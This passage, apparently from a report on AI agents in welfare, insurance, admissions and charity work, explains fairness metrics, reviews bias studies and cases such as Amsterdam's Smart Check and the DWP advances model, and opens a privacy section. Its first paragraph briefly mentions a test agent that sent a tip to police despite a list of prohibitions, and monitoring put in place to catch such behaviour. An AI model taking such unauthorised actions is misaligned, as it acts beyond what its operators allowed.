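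Organisations also have to choose between listing what an agent may not do and listing what it may do. A list of prohibitions did not stop the police tip. Allowing the model only to read pages would have stopped it, but also defeated much of the purpose of the test, which was to try out tasks on real websites. Anthropic has since accepted a similar trade-off. According to Bot Mutiny, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

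A welfare office or a charity can seldom cut its agent off so completely, because the agent's job is to act on real records. It can at least start with read-only access and add one kind of action at a time, beginning with those that staff can reverse. The donations agent could draft payments for a month while a person sends them, so the charity would learn how often the agent wrongly fills in "monthly" before any donor was charged.

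## Algorithmic bias: how it enters an agent's decisions and how it is measured

An agent can stay within its authority at every step and still treat people unfairly. The welfare office allows the benefits agent to flag any case and ask any claimant for documents, so the agent would break no limit by asking foreign-born claimants twice as often as others with similar records.

### Where bias gets in

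A language model learns from human writing, including the stereotypes in it. An admissions agent might therefore read the same sentence as confident in one applicant's essay and arrogant in another's because of the applicants' names. That association is not written in the agent's instructions, so university staff cannot find it by rereading them.

Bias can also enter through a proxy, which is information that partly reveals which group someone belongs to. The claims agent doesn't have a policyholder's ethnicity, but it has their postcode, which in many cities predicts ethnicity fairly well. An applicant's school does the same for family income. Proxies are hard to deal with because they often carry legitimate information too. A postcode helps to judge whether a flood claim is plausible, for example, but it's a poor reason to doubt that an invoice is genuine.

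The records an agent looks up can also introduce bias. A claimant who has moved five times in three years has more addresses that might fail to match than one who has lived in the same house for twenty years, even if both reported everything correctly. An agent that treats each mismatch as suspicious will flag more people from groups that move often.

Tools can introduce bias in two further ways. A tool may work less well for one group, or the agent may use different tools for different groups. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) looked for both in an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They tested it with five language models on two sets of questions, 4,500 in all. Overall accuracy often differed by only two or three percentage points between men and women, or between younger and older patients. But on questions where the agent had used a tool that outlines parts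 of the image, the gap reached 50 points in the worst case. The agent also used tools in a different order for different groups. For example, it more often returned to its image classifier after using a visualisation tool when the patient was male.

This is some of the best evidence that the steps an agent takes before answering can differ by group. However, Xu and colleagues compared different patients with different X-rays, so some of these differences may have had good medical reasons. The 50-point gap may also be based on few questions.

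### Unequal treatment before any decision

Suppose a welfare office supports 1,000 private tenants and 1,000 council tenants, and 50 people in each group have been overpaid. The benefits agent asks 400 private tenants and 200 council tenants for documents, choosing at random within each group. If every check finds any overpayment, the agent finds 20 among private tenants and 10 among council tenants.

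Suppose the agent saves those totals in its long-term memory without recording how many people it checked. Next year the totals will make private tenants look twice as risky, even though 5% of the checks in each group found something, and the agent may check even more of them. This is only an account of how bias could build up through an agent's memory, as there seem to be no published measurements of it.

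The extra requests also cause harm. If a tenth of them go unanswered and the payment system automatically suspends support, 40 private tenants and 20 council tenants lose their payments. An audit of caseworkers' decisions would miss all 60 suspensions.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether models ask for more information about some groups than others. They wrote fictional profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, each in six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In one variant of the test, the model could request one more piece of information before deciding. On the hiring profiles, Anthropic's Haiku did so in 10 of 60 runs with names typical of Black women and 5 of 60 with names typical of white women. That difference could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant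 group difference in any subject area. The result is mildly reassuring, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The model's requests also went unanswered, so the experiment could not show how more information would have affected its decisions.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Suppose the benefits agent screens two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 100 people were overpaid, and in group B, 50 were. The agent correctly flags 80% of the overpaid people in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

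A true positive (TP) is a person the agent flagged who has an overpayment, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged person who has none. A false negative (FN) is a person with an overpayment whom the agent did not flag, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged person without one.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17% | 135 ÷ 1,000 = 13.5% |
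| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |

The selection-rate ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 13.5 ÷ 17, or 0.79. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But they apply it to an outcome people want, such as a job. If the office counts the people the agent did not flag, the rates are 83% and 86.5% and the ratio is 0.96. The same flags can therefore pass or fail, depending on which outcome the office counts.

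Both groups have reason to complain. People in group A are more likely to be flagged, while 70% of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with 53% in group A. The office can correctly reply that an innocent person has the same 10% chance of being flagged in either group.

### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering would not settle this argument unless it removed the agent's errors altogether, because the four measures are tied together by arithmetic. For any group:

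odds that a flag is right = odds of an overpayment × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

In both groups, the term in brackets is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. The odds of an overpayment are 100 to 900 in group A and 50 to 950 in group B. Multiplying these by 8 gives the odds that a flag is right, which are 80 to 90 in group A and 40 to 95 in group B. These odds match the precision figures in the table.

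A group's base rate is the share of its members who have an overpayment. If base rates differ between groups but true and false positive rates are equal, precision must also differ, unless the agent never flags an innocent person or catches nobody. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out this conflict for tools that predict reoffending.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about three fairness conditions for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

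The office can still choose which measure to equalise. To match precision at 47% while still catching 40 overpayments in group B, it would have to cut that group's wrong flags from 95 to 45. Innocent people in group B would then have a 4.7% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% in group A. For a benefits agent, the false positive rate seems the better measure to equalise, because wrong flags harm innocent claimants. Precision is still worth reporting so that caseworkers know how sceptical to be of a flag.

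A real office would also not know the base rates. It would know only about the overpayments it had found, which depend on whom it investigated, as with the private tenants above. To estimate the true rates, it would have to check a random sample from each group, including people the agent never flagged.

### Asking a model about groups and watching it act

Asking a model what it thinks about different groups is the simplest test for bias, but a poor one. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had models write 100 personas for each group in each of four situations, then make a choice as each persona, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. Separately, they told the same models what someone had chosen and asked which group that person probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option.

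The study compared groups by gender, race and politics in each of the four situations, making 12 combinations. GPT-4o's choices differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12, but its direct answers differed significantly in only one. The average gap between the most and least likely groups was 55 percentage points for choices and 8 for direct answers. When officials advised people not to join a protest, 99 of 100 Asian personas complied, while none of the Black or Native American personas did. An older model, GPT-3, showed the reverse pattern, with significant bias in its direct answers in all 12 combinations but in its choices in only two.

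The 55-point gap is not an estimate of bias in claims or admissions. The prompt for each persona asked how such a person would behave in that situation, which is likely to produce stereotypes. When Li and colleagues removed that request, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in the flood scenario disappeared. A claims agent also does not play the policyholder, though it may well guess what a policyholder would prefer.

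In a follow-up, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a newer model, GPT-5.4, and to more ordinary decisions. Using 20 personas per group, they found significant gaps between groups in 506 decisions. They reran 306 of these on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups ranked in the same order in 93% and 94% of cases, respectively. These results do not show how common such gaps are, because the researchers were searching for them and rewrote scenarios that showed none.

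Some gaps recurred across unrelated decisions. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Alexander and colleagues point out how the effects could accumulate. An agent that assumes its user prefers informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of getting a written estimate. Each choice is reasonable, but the user ends up with less paperwork for a later refund or appeal. If the user later makes an insurance claim for a burst pipe, the claims agent will find fewer documents to support it.

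*AgentFairBench* tests something closer to an admissions agent's work, because the model judges someone else's application. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, Morla and colleagues found much smaller effects. Names made a statistically significant difference in four of the 34 combinations of model, subject and prompt they examined, all in hiring. The highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Names typical of white men scored lowest in all four, the opposite of the bias most such audits look for.

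A small shift in scores can still matter near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, the model Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77, but this result comes from only 24 fictional profiles. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an imagined panel discussion did not consistently widen the gaps. Each decision was a single call to a model with no working tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about bias that enters through searches or tool use.

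### Favouring some tools and suppliers

Agents often have to choose between services that do the same job. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten sets of five equivalent tools, such as five weather services, with 100 requests for each set. They ran every request five times, with a different tool at the top of the list each time. All seven models chose certain tools or certain list positions more often than others. On a measure that combines both biases, about 25% to 38% of choices would have had to change to spread them evenly.

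The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, but the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation. When they trained one small model further on text about a single tool, the model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This is direct evidence that training data can create a preference, though here the preference was for a product.

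Favouring one weather service is unfair to the other suppliers, but it becomes algorithmic bias, in the sense of unequal treatment of groups of people, only when it leaves some groups worse off than others. For example, if the claims agent always consults a repair-price service with poor data on rural areas, rural policyholders may get less than their repairs cost. The donations agent has a similar problem when it matches gifts to projects, because a small charity that writes in its second language may describe its work in words that match donors' requests less closely.

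Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a separate model list every suitable tool and then picking one at random. In their test, 99.6% of the listed tools were suitable, and the lists included 89% of all suitable tools. This is sensible for interchangeable weather services but would not suit the donations agent, because which clinic it picks from the trustees' list matters to the donor and to the clinics' patients.

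### Favouring machine-written text

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. Both descriptions were of the same item. The final version, published in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Models chose the product described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

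The models seem to have shared a preference for machine-written prose, rather than each favouring its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. In the runs that recorded the order of the two descriptions, order alone typically decided about 40% of the items.

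Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common and had several models rewrite them. After controlling for quality, the models showed a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own versions over the human ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. For example, if the people who wrote their own had a 20% chance, the others would have about a 25% to 32% chance.

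Much of this could be the same general preference for machine-written text. When the alternative came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 still preferred its own version, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. Telling the evaluating model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

Discrimination law does not usually treat people who write without AI as a protected group. But an admissions agent that preferred AI-written text would penalise applicants who obeyed a rule against AI help, and probably those who could not afford a good model.

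### What matched applications can and cannot detect

*AgentFairBench* is an example of a matched-application test, which sends a system two or more applications that are identical except for one signal, usually a name. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the signal caused the difference. Few other methods can show causation as clearly, and an organisation can run the test before the system affects real people.

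Chance can look like bias, because a model may score the same application differently each time. Haiku's hiring scores for a single profile varied by an average of 11.6 points across the six names, but they varied by about as much when the model scored identical applications repeatedly. With typical random variation, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores also tends to be about 2.25 times the gap between two. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* did not account for this and reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. Morla and colleagues later concluded that almost all of it came from the method.

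Matched tests also miss bias that works through a proxy. Suppose an admissions agent for a course that does not require advanced mathematics deducts five points from applicants whose school did not offer it. Two applications from such a school that differ only in the applicant's name both lose five points, so the test shows no difference. But if 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another went to such schools, the first group loses an average of 2 points and the second 0.5. The university would have to compare results between the groups among its real applicants to find this bias.

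Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest social class. Fictional applications usually have no correct answer, so testers cannot use them to calculate a false positive rate. A test that records only the final decision will miss extra document requests, so testers should also log each search, tool call and message.

### Whether removing protected attributes helps

Protected attributes are characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex and disability. Deleting them from the data stops an agent from using them directly, which is worth doing where they have no bearing on the decision, but it leaves proxies, the other details that can hint at them. The profiles in *AgentFairBench* never stated anyone's race or gender, yet names alone shifted some of the hiring scores. Even if a university also hid names, an essay might still mention a mosque or a girls'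 football team. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models responded differently to African American English and standard American English, so an essay's style can also hint at the writer's race.

Agents make it harder to withhold personal data from a decision because they can look it up elsewhere. If the welfare office removes nationality from its case files but lets the benefits agent query a tax register that records it, the agent can retrieve it with one query. The office would also have to hide nationality in the register's replies to the agent.

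Removing protected attributes from an agent's data sometimes makes its decisions worse. A disabled claimant may qualify for an extra bedroom, and a benefits agent without access to the disability record would flag the larger flat as a mistake. Removing these attributes also makes bias harder to measure, because comparing false positive rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent only the attributes its task requires and keep the rest in a separate file, which auditors can match to its decisions but the agent cannot open.

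## Algorithmic bias: evidence from benefits, insurance claims, admissions and charitable giving

The best-documented cases of bias in these four settings come from systems other than AI agents. In benefits and insurance, they concern older scoring tools, which rate each case and leave the next step to staff. In admissions and charitable giving, the evidence comes from experiments that asked language models without tools to judge invented people. The scoring tools affected real people, so the tools' mistakes could be counted. The experiments show the direction of a model's bias. Neither kind of evidence covers the searches and document requests that an agent makes while handling a case.

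### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, and payments may stall in the meantime. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

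Smart Check was a statistical model that gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided the outcome.

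The training data were a weak point. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from caseworkers' earlier suspicions. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and test results, found that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group's applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This differs from equalising false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results on several measures.

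| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

On the last measure, the model looks biased against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants tested and 47% of the Dutch ones had something worth investigating, so the measures were bound to give different results. The city's chosen measure also made the gap look smaller, putting it at 29%, when an innocent non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one.

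Even on that measure, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. To correct the nationality gap, the data scientists changed the training weights of past cases, giving more weight to Western applicants with errors and non-Western applicants without them, and less to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and details that are common among migrants.

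In tests, the nationality gap almost disappeared. But innocent parents had already been more likely to be flagged than other innocent applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem: a model that is fair to migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

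The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The tool also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but the share of investigations that found something hardly improved. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, which would have been easy to fix, but it found the reversal harder to explain.

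Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had 1,600 applicants, half of them women, and wrongly flagged 15% of them. A 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Even if the tool treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time. De Zwart's subgroups would be even harder to check, because dividing the applicants by sex, nationality and parenthood would create eight groups averaging 200 people and about 30 wrong flags each.

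The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It says that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems right for a pilot of this size. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would mean that nobody had human and machine results for the same applications.

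In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No tool of this kind could give that certainty on every measure of fairness. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. In March 2022 a panel of benefit recipients and advocates had given the city a simpler reason to stop. The panel thought that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

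### The Dutch childcare scandal and the UK's advances model

Amsterdam took this much care because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into debt or poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

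The algorithm was a self-learning risk model. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones and adapted with experience, without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent handling benefits could create the same kind of feedback loop through its memory. Officials made the 35,000 accusations and demanded the money, so the figure is not a count of the model's errors. A better model would not have made officials treat families less harshly.

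The United Kingdom has published figures for a scoring tool that is still in use. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then approves or refuses each flagged request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record, describes a supervised classifier, a model trained on past cases with known outcomes. It is not a language model or an agent.

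DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the year to March 2025, compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often those referrals were correct. A figure of 2 means the group's rate was twice that of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
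| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, because the model may then be reflecting real differences in fraud. It therefore accepted the results for younger people and for illness. It decided to retrain the model because of the results for older people and non-UK nationals, but kept using it in the meantime.

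Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model passes a test of equal precision. But non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, and because about the same share of those referrals were wrong, they were also about 2.27 times as likely to face a wrong referral. By Amsterdam's measure, this gap is larger than the one that led the city to rebuild Smart Check. The harm from each wrong referral is smaller, though, because the typical delay was one day.

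A referral counts as correct when a member of staff refuses the advance. If staff were harsher towards foreign nationals, their refusals would make the model look more accurate for that group than it was. To guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, DWP also sends staff some randomly chosen low-risk requests, without telling them which requests the model flagged. These measures do not address any bias that staff already have.

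The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and took no further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says DWP showed it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If so, the gap of 2.27 must come from other details in the requests. Those details may be genuine signs of fraud, proxies for nationality or some of both, and DWP cannot find out which by leaving nationality out of the model.

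Age is the only legally protected characteristic that DWP measured. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions, so nobody knows whether it treats ethnic groups or disabled people differently. The direct savings are modest. In a letter to MPs, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals, though it credits wider improvements in its controls with preventing much more fraud. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people scored at about a million a year.

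DWP is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, but the difference may not matter much to a claimant who has to find six months of bank statements.

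### Insurance claims: Huskey v State Farm

The lawsuit closest to the claims agent's work began in a federal court in Illinois in December 2022, when Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued the insurer State Farm. A second policyholder, Riian Wynn, joined the following March, and the two want to represent other homeowners in the same position. The complaint, *Huskey v State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), alleges that State Farm asks Black homeowners for more documents, makes them deal with its staff more often and takes longer to pay them. It does not allege that State Farm refused Black customers' claims outright. The plaintiffs blame another scoring tool, software that predicts which claims may be fraudulent.

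These are allegations. State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown a disparate impact, meaning a practice that harms one group more than another regardless of intent. The judge partly granted the request in September 2023, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that a judge has since denied another request to dismiss. At this stage a judge decides whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so neither ruling is a finding that State Farm's software discriminates.

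The plaintiffs base their case partly on a comparison of how State Farm handled claims by white and Black homeowners in several states. Such a comparison can show a difference but not its cause. Black homeowners might have had larger claims or older roofs, or individual staff might have treated them differently regardless of what the software predicted. Telling these explanations apart would require State Farm's scores and records for claims with similar damage.

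An insurer that logs every tool call its claims agent makes would have such records from the start. Suppose it compares 400 burst-pipe claims from each of two districts, all below £2,000 and with similar invoices. The agent requests extra documents for 80 claims in the first district and 48 in the second, and each request delays payment by six days. Every policyholder eventually gets the right amount, so an audit of payouts would not detect the difference. The average delay differs by only half a day, but 32 more households in the first district wait an extra six days for payment.

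Finding the cause of bias would be harder with an agent than with a scoring tool. An auditor testing a scoring tool can change the postcode on a claim and see at once whether the score changes. An agent may handle the same claim differently each time, so the auditor would have to repeat the test many times.

Insurify also reports that the US insurance industry's standard-setting organisation is piloting a tool to audit AI discrimination. Until someone publishes results from actual claims systems, the evidence on bias in claims handling comes mostly from one unresolved lawsuit.

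### Language models as admissions officers

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, tested how language models treat college applicants from richer and poorer families. They generated 30,000 fictional US applicants, using published statistics to make the links between income, grades and test scores realistic. They then had four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) act as admissions committee members at 60 real colleges and answer "admit" or "reject". The main experiment used about 4.8 million prompts.

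Moving up one fifth in the academic performance ranking multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by 2.45 to 3.83. But the models also strongly favoured applicants with a fee waiver, which colleges grant to those on low incomes. When the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate, a waiver multiplied the odds by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model, with performance held constant. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission without a waiver would have a 32% to 59% chance with one. Applicants whose parents had not been to college got a similar advantage.

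Less direct signs of wealth had a small effect in the opposite direction, with the models slightly preferring applicants from richer postcodes and private schools. Moving from the poorest fifth of postcodes to the richest raised the odds of admission by 12% to 32%. One plausible explanation is that the models have learned to make allowances for hardship when an application states it, but still associate richer postcodes with better students. In that case, a poor applicant who never asked for a waiver would miss out on those allowances and also be disadvantaged by their postcode.

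Whether the preference for poorer applicants counts as bias depends on what the college wants. Many US colleges consider an applicant's circumstances, so some preference would match their policies. Nghiem and colleagues think the models went too far when they rejected strong applicants for lacking hardship. The admissions agent scores people against published criteria, and if those criteria do not mention family income, even the smallest of these advantages would be unjustified.

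The models also admitted very different shares of applicants. At highly selective colleges, which accept fewer than 15% of applicants, Mistral admitted over 40% and Llama rejected almost everyone. When the researchers asked for a short justification with each decision, Llama began admitting people at plausible rates. Asking for justifications generally reduced the advantage of a fee waiver, but it also led models to reverse some decisions, often admitting weak applicants from poor families whom they had previously rejected. A university could therefore unintentionally change who gets in by adding one line to its agent's instructions.

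These models were small and already old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Each also received a list of facts, whereas an admissions agent would read essays and references, which contain many more hints about social class.

### Dividing money between people in need

The most relevant experiment for charitable giving is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which used 600 individual requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. The requesters' names suggested a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Fourteen language models rated the requests one at a time, ranked them in groups and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

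The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian applicants. When they compared requests side by side, they ranked Asian applicants slightly below white applicants. A charity that tested its agent on ratings and then used it to rank people could easily misjudge the agent's bias.

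The models also showed less bias when the test was obvious. When the requests in a group were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person a different story and rotating the names among the stories. The average difference between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share ($2,500 in a group of four). Part of the increase may be noise, since the stories themselves differed and Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction. Still, a matched-application test probably understates a model's bias if the model can detect the test.

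The reason for someone's need affected how much they received far more than their name did. On average, people who had made a poor choice received $469 less than people in need through no fault of their own, but $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Mentioning treatment or another attempt at recovery added $795.

Many donors share this preference, and surveys of attitudes to welfare show a similar pattern. But Lukk did not ask people to divide money among these appeals, so it is not known whether the models are harsher than donors. For a charity that helps people with addictions, the preference would defeat the purpose of the gift. The donations agent is not allowed to override a donor's purpose, but it could do so in effect by repeatedly judging other applicants more deserving.

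There is less evidence on how models choose between charities. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes tests of whether a model's answers change when the outcome of a bet would send money to one of two organisations. Only Claude models showed bias, in two of the five pairs, favouring Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. Matching gifts to projects is a very different task, but even a mild preference could add up. If the donations agent had 1,000 gifts of £40 to place with two equally suitable clinics and chose one of them 60% of the time, that clinic would get £24,000 and the other £16,000. No donor would notice, because each gift would have gone to a suitable clinic.

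### Whether human staff are fairer

Amsterdam's is the only one of these cases with figures on the bias of human staff. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way as Smart Check and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first version of the model was worse for vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. The reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests, but during the pilot it was biased in the same direction as they were. The city then abandoned Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers' process, which it already knew was biased.

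Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Berkers and Chen's argument has some force, because a city can test a model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, and one change to this model's training removed most of a measured gap. Changing the habits of a whole department takes years, and managers may never find out whether it worked.

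This argument applies better to scoring tools than to language models. A scoring tool always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model may not, as *AgentFairBench* showed in repeated hiring tests. An organisation can still measure a language model's average bias, but two people with the same record may get different treatment, as they might from two caseworkers.

The main counterargument is that one biased system reaches everyone. Suppose ten caseworkers screen 1,000 innocent claimants every year. Two of them wrongly flag 20% of the people they see and the other eight flag 10%, so on average the office wrongly flags 120 people a year. A scoring tool with the same error rate also flags 120. But if claimants see a randomly chosen caseworker each year and the mistakes are independent, the caseworkers wrongly flag only about 14 people (1.4%) two years running. If nothing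 in the claimants' records changes, the tool flags the same 120 people both times.

The caseworkers affect more people, about 226 over the two years compared with the tool's 120. Which is worse depends on what happens to people who are flagged. A single request for a payslip is a nuisance that may be fair to spread across more people, but repeated suspensions could lead to someone losing their home. If the 120 people also have something in common, such as frequent moves, the burden falls on one group year after year.

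Switching to another organisation may not help either. For example, a homeowner who gets poor service from one insurer gains little by moving to another that has bought the same system. Even a different system may not be enough, because language models from different companies can have the same biases, as the reruns of GPT-5.4's decisions showed.

A welfare office could test whether its benefits agent is fairer than its caseworkers by having both screen the same files for a few months without seeing each other's flags. It would then investigate a random sample of all the files to find out how many errors each had missed and in which groups. DWP already sends staff a random sample of requests that its model rated as low risk, so the method is practical. The drawback is that some people who have done nothing wrong and are not under suspicion will have to answer questions.

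## Privacy breaches: how agents expose personal data

An agent sometimes needs private information to treat people fairly. If an admissions agent has no record that an applicant was ill before her exams, it will score a poor grade as though she had been well. But an agent that can write emails, save notes and update records can also pass that information to people who should not have it.

### One applicant's medical note

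Suppose an applicant had several epileptic seizures in the spring, missed seven weeks of school and got a C in chemistry. The university invites applicants to explain such circumstances, so she uploads a letter from her neurologist. The letter gives her diagnosis and medication, and mentions that her mother has depression.

She gave the university the letter for one purpose. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory, holds that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), this depends on people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting, not on whether a fact is public or private. An admissions officer may therefore read the letter to judge the chemistry grade, but the accommodation office may not use it to choose her room. Even if all her classmates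 know about the seizures, the university may not mention them to a classmate who has also applied.

The admissions agent could break these norms at six points.

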